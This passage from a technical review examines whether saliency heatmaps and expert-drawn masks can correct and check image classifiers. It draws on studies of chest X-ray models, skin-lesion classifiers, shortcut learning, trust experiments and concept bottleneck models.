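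*Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (Rao, Böhle and colleagues, 2023) provides stronger evidence that the marks matter. It uses Waterbirds-100, a dataset of birds pasted onto backgrounds. In the training images, every waterbird is on water and every landbird is on land, so only the expert's marks, not the labels, show whether the task is to recognise the bird or the background. In the test images, each kind of bird is equally likely to be on either background.

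The researchers drew boxes around the birds in 1% of the training images. In one experiment they rewarded networks for putting the heat inside the boxes, and in another for putting it outside. They then looked at test images of waterbirds on land, where the bird and the background suggest different answers.

| What the boxes favoured | Answers that followed the bird | Answers that followed the background |
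|---|---|---|
| No boxes | 43.4% | 56.6% |
| The bird | 56.1% | 43.9% |
| The background | 37.2% | 62.8% |

The same boxes shifted the networks' answers in opposite directions, depending on whether the researchers favoured the area inside or outside them. A general benefit from having a penalty can't explain this. But the effect is moderate. Guidance towards the bird didn't remove the shortcut, as the networks still followed the background in 44% of these images.

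Rao and colleagues obtained these figures with B-cos networks, not Grad-CAM. A B-cos network is designed so that its score splits exactly into pixel contributions, which its saliency map shows. A Grad-CAM map can differ more from the network's computation, so Grad-CAM corrections may work less well on this test.

Together, the experiments answer part of Viviano and colleagues' objection. Marks can contain information that the labels lack, and that information can change a network's outputs. The objection still applies to using the heatmap to measure how much those outputs have changed.

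### How much does an expert have to mark?

A radiologist can't outline thousands of lesions to correct one network. The experiments suggest that far fewer marks can be enough, at least to change which regions the heatmap highlights.

Rao and colleagues tested this on PASCAL VOC 2007 with boxes around objects. When only 25 training images (1% of the total) had boxes, the share of heat inside the boxes in the test images rose by up to 23 points, while the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell by 0.3 points. Boxes on 10% of the images worked almost as well as boxes on all of them. These results again come from B-cos networks, although they also guided Grad-CAM heatmaps of an ordinary ResNet-50 towards the objects.

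The marks can be rough if the loss allows for it. Rao and colleagues enlarged the boxes by up to 50%, so that they contained more background. Results got much worse with a loss that rewarded even heat throughout the box, but barely changed with one that measured only the share of heat inside it. This second kind of loss is closer to what a physician means by drawing a generous polygon around a lung.

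Friedrich and colleagues found that RRR needed only a few dozen masks to overcome the artificial shortcut, a square, while counterexamples needed considerably more. When the masks covered only part of the square, RRR's gain on the digits barely changed, from 19.9 points to 19.6. But RRR-G's gain fell from 18.5 points to 9.5, and the gain from counterexamples fell from 20 to 6.7. Experts who correct Grad-CAM heatmaps may therefore have to mark the whole shortcut, which is awkward on a coarse grid that shows its outline poorly.

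With HINT, complete masks did not improve accuracy on the clothing pictures in this test, but incomplete ones raised it by 21 points. The expert's judgement was the same in both cases, so the result depended heavily on how the loss handled mask size.

An expert can also correct a network that has already been trained. Friedrich and colleagues trained networks for 50 epochs, until the networks relied on the square, and only then switched on the corrections. Four of the six methods, including RRR-G, recovered the lost accuracy. This matters because an expert usually starts working with a network after someone else has trained it.

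### Building a shortcut-free test set

When no shortcut-free test set exists, researchers can often make one by editing images, as Schramowski and colleagues did with the leaves. How they edit the images determines which faults they can find.

Removing the shortcut tests whether a network can classify images without it, but not how the network responds when the shortcut appears in the wrong place, such as a tag on a car. Randomising or reversing the shortcut tests both, in this case by removing the tag from photographs of horses and adding it to photographs of other classes.

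The researcher should run the original network on the same edited images, because filling in a background or pasting in a tag creates new edges and colours that can lower accuracy by themselves. On the edited images, the corrected leaf network scored 82% and the original scored 50%, so the correction had helped substantially, even though 82% looked poor next to 95%.

Accuracy on each group of images matters as well as overall accuracy. Rao and colleagues' guided networks were 71.2% accurate overall on Waterbirds-100, but only 56.1% accurate on waterbirds on land. If images where the bird and background conflict are rare in a test set, a high average can hide almost complete failure on them.

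The strength of the penalty must also be chosen without the final test images. Otherwise, the value will suit those images in particular, and the result will be too optimistic.

Even a careful test covers only the shortcuts that someone has thought of. When Friedrich and colleagues corrected a network's use of coloured patches in skin images, they noticed from the new heatmaps that the dark corners of some pictures were another possible shortcut, which they had not known about. A test set without patches would still have contained these corners.

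## Do heatmaps help experts judge single predictions?

Hospital staff can test a network on edited images before installing it, but a radiologist reading one patient's scan has only the network's output and perhaps a heatmap. Most research on whether the heatmap helps concerns chest X-rays, and much of it measures only whether the heatmap highlights the areas where a radiologist would look.

### Heatmaps and radiologists' regions

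In 2022, Saporta, Rajpurkar, Lungren and colleagues published the first comparison of saliency maps with radiologists across several findings on chest X-rays. Eurasia Review's *Common Approach To Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready For Prime Time* describes tests of seven saliency methods on ten conditions, including lung lesions, fluid around the lungs and an enlarged heart. According to AuntMinnie's *Solving the 'black box'*, the researchers used an ensemble of 30 convolutional networks for each combination of saliency method and architecture. Two radiologists with 18 and 27 years of experience outlined the findings, and three others did so independently, providing a human benchmark.

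All seven methods did worse than the radiologists. Dowling, Porubcin and Czajka note in *AutoSIGHT* (2025) that even Grad-CAM, the best of them, fell well short. Rajpurkar concluded that saliency maps were "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions".

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) report figures for Grad-CAM alone in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* They trained a convolutional network (DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They counted a hit when the hottest point of the heatmap lay inside the region radiologists had outlined. On 520 findings in X-rays from Stanford Hospital, the hit rate was 57.5% for DenseNet-121 and 38.1% for the transformer. Radiologists who marked the most representative point of each finding had a hit rate of 88.8%.

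These averages hide large differences between findings. DenseNet-121's heatmaps hit an enlarged heart in 96.4% of cases in X-rays from the NIH, but hit pleural thickening (of the lining around the lungs) in only 5.3% of cases in X-rays from Hanoi. The coarse grid probably explains part of this, because each cell of DenseNet-121's last layer covers 32 by 32 pixels, while a thickened lining can be a thin line along the edge of the lung. *XBench* (2025) also notes that saliency methods often fail to locate small findings.

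Radiologists also differ from one another in the regions they mark. *CheXthought* (2026), a dataset of how clinicians read chest X-rays, compared the regions two readers marked on the same image and found a mean intersection over union of 0.60 across 56,248 pairs. Two regions of equal size with that score share three quarters of their area. More experienced readers did not agree more closely, since the median was 0.630 for doctors in their second year of specialist training and 0.602 for senior physicians. A heatmap that differs somewhat from one radiologist's outline may therefore differ no more than a colleague's outline would.

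When the heat clearly falls somewhere else, the heatmap may be unfaithful, or the network may have used something the radiologist considers irrelevant. In the second case, the heatmap is a valuable warning. *Cross-modal triage network* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with a system that sorts chest X-rays by severity. Experts graded 116 heatmaps made from the system's cross-attention, not with Grad-CAM. They found 54.3% acceptable and gave 26.7% the lowest grade, mostly because the heat lay on pacemaker leads and other medical devices.

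The grading scheme counts heat on a pacemaker as a failure to locate the disease. But patients with such devices are often seriously ill, so a network could have learned to infer severity from the device. If the heatmaps were faithful, those with the lowest grade would be the most useful, because they would show experts that the network relies on this shortcut.

The acceptable heatmaps did not mean that the system's ratings were right. In a separate check on 100 X-rays, its severity ratings agreed with a radiologist's only slightly more than chance would predict (weighted kappa 0.14, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

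### Comparison with an average position

A high hit rate can mean little if a finding is nearly always in the same place. The heart occupies roughly the same part of every chest X-ray, so a fixed mark there would hit an enlarged heart almost every time, without any network.

Researchers at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad used this idea to audit four vision-language models, MAIRA-2, MedGemma-4B, LLaVA-Med-1.5 and LLaVA-1.5. The MICCAI 2026 conference on medical image computing accepted the work. A Russian-language report, *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* (2026), says the team compared the models' attention heatmaps with radiologists' marks in three public datasets and an additional group of patients with pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. MAIRA-2's heatmaps overlapped the marks best, followed by MedGemma's and then the two LLaVA models'.

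The researchers also compared the heatmaps with anatomical templates, which mark the average position of a finding. On typical cases, the models did no better than the templates. MAIRA-2 and MedGemma located the finding from the image itself only in unusual cases, where it differed clearly from the average.

Suppose that 80 of 100 patients have fluid at the bottom of the left lung and 20 have it elsewhere. A template that always marks the bottom of the left lung gets 80 hits. If a model gets the same 80 hits, the radiologist learns nothing from it about the individual patient, but you couldn't see this from its overall hit rate. A pointer to the right place would help most with the other 20 patients.

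Two radiologists also rated heatmaps for 124 cases. They preferred MedGemma's to MAIRA-2's, although MAIRA-2's ranked higher by overlap. According to The New Indian Express, the researchers explained that a radiologist needs to examine the area around an abnormality to judge its extent, so a broad heatmap may be more useful than one that fits the lesion tightly. Two people are too few to establish what radiologists in general prefer, and their preference doesn't show which heatmaps are more faithful.

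For someone checking a diagnosis, the more important result from the audit is that localisation got worse when the researchers withheld diagnostic information from the models. The principal investigator, Syed Faizan, suggested that the models may diagnose first and then use the diagnosis to place the heatmap. If so, a model that wrongly diagnosed a collapsed lung would highlight the place where collapsed lungs usually appear, and the heatmap would seem to confirm the mistake.

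*Attention Without Grounding* used a different control, boxes moved to the wrong place. In 637 X-rays, 3.7% of MedGemma's attention fell inside the box around the finding, while the moved boxes received between 4.2% and 5.2%. On a second set of X-rays with exact outlines, no heatmap method for vision-language models put more than 22% of the heat inside the outline. In the same kind of test, heatmaps from two ordinary classifiers trained on chest X-rays matched the right outlines significantly better than shuffled ones. The poor results therefore come from the vision-language models or the methods for explaining them, not from the use of X-rays. MedGemma did better in the Hyderabad audit, at least on unusual cases, but the two audits used different images and controls.

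Some of these models may hardly use the image, which leaves little in it for a heatmap to explain. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) reports that text-only models were about as accurate as models that also received the X-ray. The name of a finding in the question can be enough for a good guess, since some findings are much more common than others. *Attention Without Grounding* cites related work in which LLaVA-RAD's answers matched its text-only answers 99.1% of the time. A heatmap for such an answer still has a hottest point somewhere on the X-ray, and an expert can't tell from it that the answer came from the wording of the question.

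Asking a model to state the location directly has similar limits. In *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025), GPT-4 and GPT-5 did relatively well on findings with a consistent anatomical position, but did worse overall than a convolutional network and human readers. MedGemma did worst and often gave locations where the finding could not anatomically occur, though a radiologist can easily catch such mistakes.

### Right and wrong predictions look alike

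A heatmap can help an expert judge a single prediction only if it looks different when the prediction is wrong. Chapagai and colleagues tested this on 303,768 predictions per network, each about one finding in one X-ray. The X-rays came from the NIH, where the networks had been trained, from Stanford, and from two hospitals in Hanoi.

When DenseNet-121 flagged a finding, it was wrong 64% of the time at the NIH, 47% at Stanford and 57% in Hanoi. The NIH figure may be too high because software extracted the labels there from written reports, while groups of radiologists agreed on the labels for the other hospitals.

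For each heatmap, the researchers computed how strongly the heat was concentrated on the chest. They marked a region $R$ around the lungs and heart and divided its share of the heat by its share of the image:

$$E = \frac{\text{share of the heat inside } R}{\text{share of the image inside } R}$$

If the region covers half of the image and contains 80% of the heat, $E$ is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. If the heat is spread evenly over the image, $E$ is 1. A low value would suggest that the network used the edge of the picture, a label or something else irrelevant.

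DenseNet-121's heatmaps had typical values between 1.55 and 1.67 for both correct and wrong flags. The table compares this measure with the network's confidence, which is how far the class score lay above the threshold for flagging the finding. The table's values are AUCs for ranking correct flags above wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance.

| X-rays from | Wrong flags | Separation by confidence | Separation by heatmap |
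|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 64% | 0.646 | 0.484 |
| Stanford | 47% | 0.607 | 0.487 |
| Hanoi | 57% | 0.685 | 0.618 |

The model's confidence was a mediocre guide to whether a flag was correct, but it was better than the heatmap at every site. The heatmap was useless at the two American hospitals, while in Hanoi, flags with a concentrated heatmap were noticeably more likely to be correct.

Much of the apparent success in Hanoi came from mixing different findings. If flags for an enlarged heart were usually right and always had concentrated heatmaps, while flags for pneumonia were usually wrong and always had diffuse ones, concentration would separate right from wrong flags overall, but only by indicating which finding the network had flagged, which the radiologist already knows. When Chapagai and colleagues looked at one finding at a time, the typical score in Hanoi dropped to 0.53.

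The researchers also tested whether heatmaps help detect errors when combined with confidence. They fitted an error detector on NIH patients using confidence and the stability of the answer when they slightly altered the X-ray, with or without the concentration of the heatmap. Including the heatmap produced no meaningful improvement at any hospital, and in Hanoi it lowered the detector's score for DenseNet-121 by 0.023. After accounting for the other two measures, predictions with concentrated heatmaps were slightly more often wrong at the NIH but more often right in Hanoi. A radiologist who had learned from experience what a suspicious heatmap looks like could face the same problem after moving to another hospital.

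If the Hanoi radiologists had kept only the half of DenseNet-121's flags with the highest confidence, the share of wrong flags would have fallen from 56.6% to 42.1%. Keeping the half with the most concentrated heatmaps would have reduced it only to 50.3%. At the NIH, selecting flags by their heatmaps would have been slightly worse than keeping them all.

The network's structure helps explain this. Because DenseNet-121 uses global average pooling, its class activation map only divides the class score among the cells of the grid. For a false alarm, the map can show the radiologist where the network found evidence, but it provides no independent information about whether that evidence was a sign of disease.

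Heatmaps could be more useful than these scores suggest. The study measured only whether the heat lies on the chest, and fewer than 3% of DenseNet-121's flags fell below the level expected from an even spread. A radiologist can apply much finer knowledge. For example, heat in the middle of the heart would count as well placed by this measure but would look strange next to a diagnosis of collapsed lung. No radiologist took part in the error-detection test, so it rules out a simple automatic check but not every use of a heatmap by an expert.

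However, expert knowledge helps only when the wrong prediction comes with an implausible heatmap. Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026), in *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, warn that a plausible heatmap can accompany an incorrect prediction, and that hospital teams increasingly inspect heatmaps before they put a system into use. Many false alarms probably come from shadows that resemble the disease and appear where a radiologist would expect it, so their heatmaps would look plausible.

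### Findings that the network misses

A network can also fail to flag a disease that is present. DenseNet-121 flagged 42.4% of the X-rays with fluid in the lungs at the NIH but only 0.8% at Stanford. It still tended to score affected X-rays higher than unaffected ones at Stanford, but nearly all of the scores fell below the threshold chosen at the NIH. A radiologist would see no sign of these misses on a display that shows heatmaps only for flagged findings.

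The heatmaps for unflagged findings did contain some information about which ones the network had missed. Chapagai and colleagues paired missed findings with findings that DenseNet-121 had correctly ruled out. The missed finding had the more concentrated heatmap in about 65% of pairs at the NIH, 70% at Stanford and 78% in Hanoi. They interpret these as near misses, where the network detected fairly strong evidence but not quite enough to flag the finding.

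Here too, confidence largely made the heatmap unnecessary, because a score just below the threshold already indicates a near miss. Heatmaps helped somewhat to detect missed findings when the researchers refitted the detector with labelled X-rays from Stanford or Hanoi. A hospital with such labels could also use them to choose a better threshold, which would address the cause of the misses more directly.

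### Do clinicians make better decisions?

Localisation scores and error detectors are indirect evidence of whether explanations improve decisions. To test this directly, researchers have to give some clinicians the output alone and others the output with an explanation, then compare their diagnoses.

Chapagai and colleagues cite a randomised study of this kind, in which explanations did not offset the harm done by a systematically biased model. This case is important for oversight because such a model repeats the same kind of mistake, so a clinician who recognised the fault once could watch for it afterwards. Similarly, saliency maps had only a weak effect in the experiments with animal classifiers.

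Other forms of explanation may be easier to check. LMU München's press release *Medizinische Diagnosen* describes a randomised experiment in which 101 radiologists diagnosed real cases from images such as CT and MRI scans. One group worked without AI. The others received suggestions from a multimodal language model as a single diagnosis, a list of possible diagnoses, or a step-by-step explanation in words that covered image features, clinical clues and reasons to exclude alternatives.

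Radiologists with the step-by-step explanations were the most accurate, 12.2 percentage points above the group without AI. When the model's suggestions were wrong, radiologists were more likely to follow them if they came as a list of possible diagnoses. The researchers see this as a sign of automation bias, or relying too readily on a machine's output. They add that a list can seem to cover every possibility, so doctors stop looking for others.

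The experiment did not include heatmaps, so it can't show that text works better. But it suggests that heatmaps lack claims a radiologist can check against the scan, such as a statement that a lesion has a sharp border or a reason for ruling out an infection. A red area over the lesion only shows the radiologist where to look.

The benefit also doesn't show that the written steps accurately described how the model reached its diagnosis. To help an expert judge a single prediction, the steps only have to look worse when the prediction is wrong. The heatmaps in the chest X-ray study did not look worse when the predictions were wrong.

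### When explanations raise or lower trust

Schramowski and colleagues, who worked on the sugar beet leaves, also studied how explanations affect trust. They surveyed 106 people online, recruited through Facebook and a forum for computer science students. Each participant watched a simulated AI learn to classify black-and-white pictures of three by three pixels. The researchers told participants the correct rule, that a picture is positive if both top corners are white.

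Participants saw 30 pictures in three blocks, each with the AI's answer and the correct one. The AI's accuracy rose from 50% in the first block to 100% in the last. A group of 33 saw no explanations. The other groups saw red dots on the two pixels that supposedly mattered most. For the group of 36, the dots settled on the two top corners from the sixth picture on. For the group of 37, they settled on the two pixels at the top right, which correspond to a wrong rule, from the twelfth picture on.

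After each block, participants rated how much they trusted that the AI had learned the correct rule. In the groups shown correct explanations or none, trust rose significantly between the first block and the last. In the group shown wrong explanations, it did not change significantly, even though the AI was by then getting every answer right. Schramowski and colleagues conclude that people do not forgive a wrong explanation even when the prediction is correct.

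A questionnaire at the end confirmed the difference. People who had seen wrong explanations trusted the AI significantly less than either of the other groups did. People who had seen correct explanations did not trust it significantly more than those who had seen none.

The caution was reasonable, but the wrong explanations should also have raised doubts about whether the dots showed how the AI actually decided. In a random picture, the correct rule and the wrong rule highlighted by the dots give the same answer three times out of four. If the last ten pictures had been random, an AI that followed the wrong rule would have had only about a 6% chance of getting them all right. Getting all ten right was therefore some evidence that the AI had learned the correct rule and that the dots did not show how it actually decided. The questions measured trust in the AI, so the answers could not show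 whether anyone had considered this.

Everyone in the survey knew the complete rule and could see at once that a dot was in the wrong place, but clinicians seldom have that advantage. A radiologist uses a network because the right answer is uncertain, and several regions of a scan may seem reasonable for the heatmap to highlight. The survey shows that people can react strongly to a visibly wrong explanation, but it provides no evidence about the more dangerous case, in which the prediction is wrong and the heatmap looks right.

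In that case, a heatmap could increase trust when trust should fall. Chapagai and colleagues cite an argument that such explanations give false reassurance about individual patients. They recommend that hospitals monitor a network by its confidence instead of its saliency maps. A radiologist would then see how far a score lies from the threshold and, ideally, what share of similar flags have proved wrong at that hospital.

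Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, Article 14 will require providers to design those systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on the output. The article mentions interpretation tools but does not require heatmaps.

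## What can an expert not say by marking a region?

### Where, not what

Suppose a network labels a photograph of a mole "melanoma", and the Grad-CAM heatmap highlights the mole but not the skin around it, as a dermatologist would want. The network could still be relying on a pink tint that one clinic's camera gives its photographs. If most of that clinic's patients had melanoma, the network could have learned to associate the tint with melanoma. If it detects the tint from the colour of dark pigment, the heatmap will highlight the mole even though the network does not use the mole's ragged border, which the dermatologist would have used.

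An expert can't use a mask to correct the network's reliance on the mole's tint. If she marks the surrounding skin as irrelevant, the penalty on the heatmap is zero, because all the heat is already on the mole. A loss that rewards heat on the mole would change little for the same reason. Marking the mole as irrelevant would discourage the network from using the border as well as the tint.

Colour does influence real classifiers of skin lesions. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, audited five of them, including two smartphone apps. They trained generative models to alter a photograph until the classifier's output changed, producing one version classified as benign and one as malignant. Two dermatologists compared thousands of these images, without knowing which version was which, and wrote down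 the differences. For one classifier, they noted that the pinkness of the surrounding skin differed in 42% of the pairs.

The researchers then checked this finding by shifting the colours of 20,260 photographs. Making the photographs pinker lowered the output of DeepDerm, a reproduction of a well-known academic classifier, by up to 0.17, towards benign. The same change made the output of Scanoma, one of the apps, more malignant. DeGrave and colleagues think saliency maps would have missed most of the cues they found, because signs such as darker pigment or several colours overlap or spread across the picture.

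A network can also use a relevant feature as evidence for the wrong diagnosis. Dermatologists associate darker pigment with melanoma, but one of the five classifiers treated it as a sign of a benign lesion in images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin. The classifier had never trained on such images. A heatmap for "benign" could highlight the pigment, and a dermatologist could not object to the region because the pigment is relevant to the diagnosis.

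*Deep neural network or dermatologist?* (2019) proposes using saliency maps only as a warning. A map that clearly highlights an irrelevant region, such as the dark corners of a picture, can be a reason to ignore the prediction, but a map that highlights the lesion does not show that the network has learned anything clinically meaningful.

The same problem appears in a simpler form with coloured digits. Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020), in *Right for the Right Concept*, describe a network trained on handwritten digits in which each number had its own colour. It classified 100% of the training images correctly, but only 23% of test images where the colours no longer matched. When it labelled a zero "nine" because it was coloured like the nines, Grad-CAM highlighted the zero, which was the right object. Only someone who knew how the colours were distributed in training could have explained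 the error.

Ross and colleagues' penalty on pixel gradients doesn't easily separate colour from shape either, because the red-channel values of a red digit encode both its colour and its outline. Counterexamples with random colours would separate the two, and software can instantly recolour a digit or a skin photograph. But the expert would only think to add them if she suspected that the network was using colour, and nothing in the heatmap would suggest that.

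### Reasons without a region of their own

Tint, brightness and sharpness are properties of the whole image. If a network relies on one of them, the heatmap will still highlight some area, depending on where the feature maps happen to respond. An expert could mark the whole image or nothing, but neither would identify the property at fault.

The absence of a sign has no region at all. In the skin study, Scanoma mistook a benign lesion for melanoma partly because the surrounding skin lacked prominent grooves. Suppose that a simple network computes its melanoma score as

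$$y = 2 - \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}$$

where $A$ is a feature map that responds to grooves. On smooth skin the map is zero everywhere and the score is 2. On skin with grooves that add up to 2, the score is 0. Grad-CAM gives the map a weight of −1 and multiplies it by zero, so the heatmap for the smooth skin is blank. The score comes entirely from the constant, which belongs to no cell.

Relations between parts are also hard to mark. If a class requires both a cube and a cylinder, an expert can outline the two objects, but her outlines can't show that both are required, or that one must be larger than the other or to its left. A heatmap that highlights both objects looks the same whether the network needs both or would accept either.

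Finally, two features may occupy the same place. Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, studied classifiers for 40 attributes of faces, among them "pointy nose" and "big nose". Heat on the nose would look sensible for either. To tell such features apart, they used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a list of numbers and rebuilds it. They moved the numbers in the direction that lowered the output for "pointy nose", rebuilt the face and ran the other classifiers on it. For each of those, they computed the relative change:

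$$\frac{\text{change in the other classifier's output}}{\text{change in the output for "pointy nose"}}$$

A value near 1 suggests that the two classifiers use the same features, and a value near −1 suggests that they use them in opposite ways. As the output for "pointy nose" fell, the output for "big nose" rose, as one would expect. The outputs for "arched eyebrows" and "rosy cheeks" also fell, and Cohen and colleagues think these two links to "pointy nose" are probably spurious correlations.

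They tested the method by introducing a deliberate fault, adding 0.3 times the output for "arched eyebrows" to the output for "smiling". On an example face, the relative change for eyebrows rose from 0.01 to 0.97. The method depends on what the autoencoder can generate, and it can reveal only cues that already have a classifier.

A mask sometimes omits the names an expert has given to the signs it marks. *Fine-tuning of explainable CNNs for skin lesion classification based on dermatologists' feedback* (Kadir, Nunnari and Sonntag, 2023) used a dataset with separate masks for five dermatological signs, including streaks, globules and pigment networks. To simulate a dermatologist's correction of a Grad-CAM heatmap, the study merged the five masks into one. The merged mask still marks where a dermatologist would look, but no longer distinguishes a streak from a globule.

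They fine-tuned a network to recognise melanomas, ordinary moles and benign keratoses using the labels, the merged masks or both. Overlap is intersection over union, and average sensitivity is balanced accuracy over the three classes.

| Fine-tuning on | Overlap | Melanomas recognised | Average sensitivity | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 0.106 | 74% | 70% | 74% |
| Masks | 0.18 | 49% | 66% | 76% |
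| Both | 0.127 | 78% | 70% | 64% |

With the masks alone, the heatmaps matched the signs better, but the network missed about half of the melanomas. With the masks and labels together, overall accuracy was ten points lower than with the labels alone, although Kadir and colleagues conclude that adding the masks does not harm classification. Their conclusion does hold for average sensitivity.

### When the expert is unsure or mistaken

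Even when the evidence is in a specific region, the expert may not know where, as with the infected sugar beet leaves that had no visible spots. The corrected network relied mainly on wavelengths that colour photographs don't record, so a mask based on what people can see might have excluded the best evidence.

Skin images present a similar risk. Brown spots on the skin around a lesion can indicate a patient's age or past exposure to the sun, which is a risk factor for melanoma, but DeGrave and colleagues note that no established guideline for diagnosing melanoma includes them. A dermatologist who marks all the surrounding skin as irrelevant would forbid the spots along with the ruler marks and the hair. She might still be right, because the spots made some classifiers more likely to predict "malignant" and others "benign". But she cannot use a mask to permit the spots only as evidence for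 melanoma.

The people who draw the masks also differ in skill. Dowling and colleagues describe this problem in the detection of fake irises, such as printed photographs and glass eyes held up to a scanner. Earlier work improved networks by training them on regions that people had marked, but many of those people were not experts, and their marks can push a network towards features that an expert would disregard. The instructions made this worse by requiring five regions per image, so people with fewer than five reasons had to add arbitrary regions and people with more had to leave some out.

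Dowling and colleagues see eye tracking as a more natural way to collect this information, since it records where people look without asking them to draw anything. Their system, AutoSIGHT, estimates from eye movements whether a person is an expert. They published recordings of 6 experts and 53 non-experts who judged whether iris images were normal. On people it had not trained on, the system's AUC was 0.75 with five seconds of eye tracking and 0.83 with up to 30 seconds. Six experts is a very small sample, and an AUC of 0.75 means the system would rank a non-expert above an expert about a quarter of the time.

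The aim of AutoSIGHT is to select recordings that show expertise and use them to train future networks. The paper covers only the selection, so it doesn't show whether a detector trained on such recordings would be better. Dowling and colleagues mention medical studies that have built experts' gaze into AI models, but those studies identified experts by their medical degrees and years of practice instead of testing their skill.

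Gaze has drawbacks as a training target. A radiologist looks at a healthy lung to rule out a collapse, so her gaze marks places she examined and dismissed as well as those that decided the diagnosis. Gaze can also reflect difficulty. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* tracked the eyes of 76 dermatologists and found that they stopped more often when a lesion was complex or when the dermatologists disagreed with the AI. Training a network to match its heatmap to such a recording would therefore reward it for highlighting areas where the expert hesitated.

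Keeping gaze out of training also preserves it as an independent check, which it cannot be once it is part of the loss. Stefani and colleagues train networks only on labels, then compare their heatmaps with recordings of people looking at birds, faces and chest X-rays. Any agreement therefore arose without the networks being trained to match the recordings.

### Editing named concepts

If an expert can't express an objection by marking a region, the network can be built to base its output on named features. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019) describes a company that detects facial expressions in video. Its detector for raised cheeks focused on the mouth, which was acceptable for detecting smiles but not raised cheeks. One way the company deals with such problems is to train a separate model for each important descriptor, such as closed eyes or yawning, and then fit a simple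 model to their outputs.

A concept bottleneck model does this within one network. One part of the network, $g$, turns the image $x$ into values for concepts that experts have named, and another part, $f$, computes the answer from those values alone:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

To train a concept bottleneck model, people must label the concepts in the training images as well as the final answer. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) used knee X-rays to predict the severity of arthritis from ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. A radiologist who sees that the model has mistaken a shadow for a bone spur can change that concept's value, and the model immediately computes a new answer from the edited concepts. Unlike a correction in XIL, this edit changes one prediction and leaves the network's weights unchanged. *Harmful Partial Interventions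 and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) mentions later methods that learn to reapply earlier edits.

Experts seem able to use explanations given in the terms of their own field. In the study of 76 dermatologists, AI help with detailed dermatological explanations raised balanced accuracy by 2.8 percentage points over the same kind of help without explanations. The participants diagnosed only 16 images, and this comparison did not include heatmaps.

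But correcting a concept can make the answer worse. Suppose a simplified model adds the values for narrowing and bone spurs to get the severity. The true values are 2 for narrowing and 1 for bone spurs, but the model predicts 1 and 2, so its sum of 3 is still right. If the radiologist corrects only the narrowing, the sum becomes 4. Correcting both brings it back to 3. Verghese and colleagues call the error caused by correcting only some concepts "partial intervention harm", and expect it to matter in practice because a model may have hundreds of concepts and nobody will check them all.

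A concept's value can also carry information that its name doesn't cover, which researchers call leakage. For example, a model might give ragged borders a value of 0.80 in ordinary photographs and 0.95 in tinted ones. The dermatologist sees "ragged border" in both cases and agrees, but $f$ answers "melanoma" only when the value is above 0.90, so the camera's tint determines the answer through a concept she approved. If she confirms the ragged border in an ordinary photograph by setting the value to 1, the answer changes to "melanoma" even if the lesion is benign.

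*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) classifies leakage as a form of shortcut learning. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures it by how much a model's accuracy exceeds the best possible using only the true concepts. If the best possible accuracy is 85% and the model reaches 90%, some of its answers must depend on something other than those concepts.

Leakage is most likely when the list of concepts is incomplete, as it is when an expert can't name all the evidence. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) reports that models then tend to store the missing information in the concepts they have. A strict bottleneck would prevent this but reduce accuracy, so many newer models include an extra channel for information that the named concepts don't cover.

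Researchers disagree about how much harm this does. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that models can remain accurate and correctable if an edit leaves the extra information intact and each concept's own information stays in its own place. Verghese and colleagues proved that such conditions are not enough by constructing cases where the concepts' information is exactly in its place and the extra channel misses almost nothing, but correcting a concept still increases the error by an arbitrarily large amount. These are worst cases, so they don't show how often ordinary models behave this way.

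In their experiments, edits did more harm when the list of concepts was incomplete. Training a model to answer well after an expert has corrected every concept reduced the harm from full corrections, but did not reliably prevent harm from partial ones. They therefore added a penalty whenever correcting one more concept increases the error. In the arthritis example, the step from 3 to 4 would incur this penalty. Together, the two kinds of training substantially reduced how often partial corrections did harm and how much harm they did, while accuracy held up.

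### Correcting a table of objects

Stammer and colleagues combined named concepts with XIL, so that an expert's objection to a concept changes the network. Their system separates a picture into objects and fills in a table with one row per object and columns for shape, size, colour, material and position. A second network classifies the picture from this table. Integrated Gradients then scores how much each entry contributed to the answer. The expert marks entries that should or should not count, and so can object to the colour of a cube while accepting its shape. An explanation loss compares the scores with these marks.

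They tested this on CLEVR-Hans3, a set of computer-generated scenes in three classes. One class always contains a large cube and a large cylinder. The cube is always grey in the training scenes, but its colour is random in the test scenes. A second class has a similar shortcut involving material. For comparison, they trained a convolutional network and corrected its Grad-CAM heatmaps with accurate masks of the relevant objects.

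| Model | Feedback | Accuracy with the shortcuts | Accuracy on test scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | None | 99.6% | 70.3% |
| Convolutional network | Masks of the relevant objects | 99.7% | 70.8% |
| Table of objects | None | 98.6% | 81.7% |
| Table of objects | Entries that should count | 100.0% | 91.3% |

The masks moved the heat onto the right objects but barely changed the accuracy, because the grey colour and the cube are in the same place. Feedback on the table raised accuracy by almost ten points. On a larger version with seven classes, masks raised accuracy from 84.5% to 89.3%, and feedback on the table raised it from 91.0% to 95.0%. Marking regions can therefore be useful even when some of the shortcuts have no region of their own.

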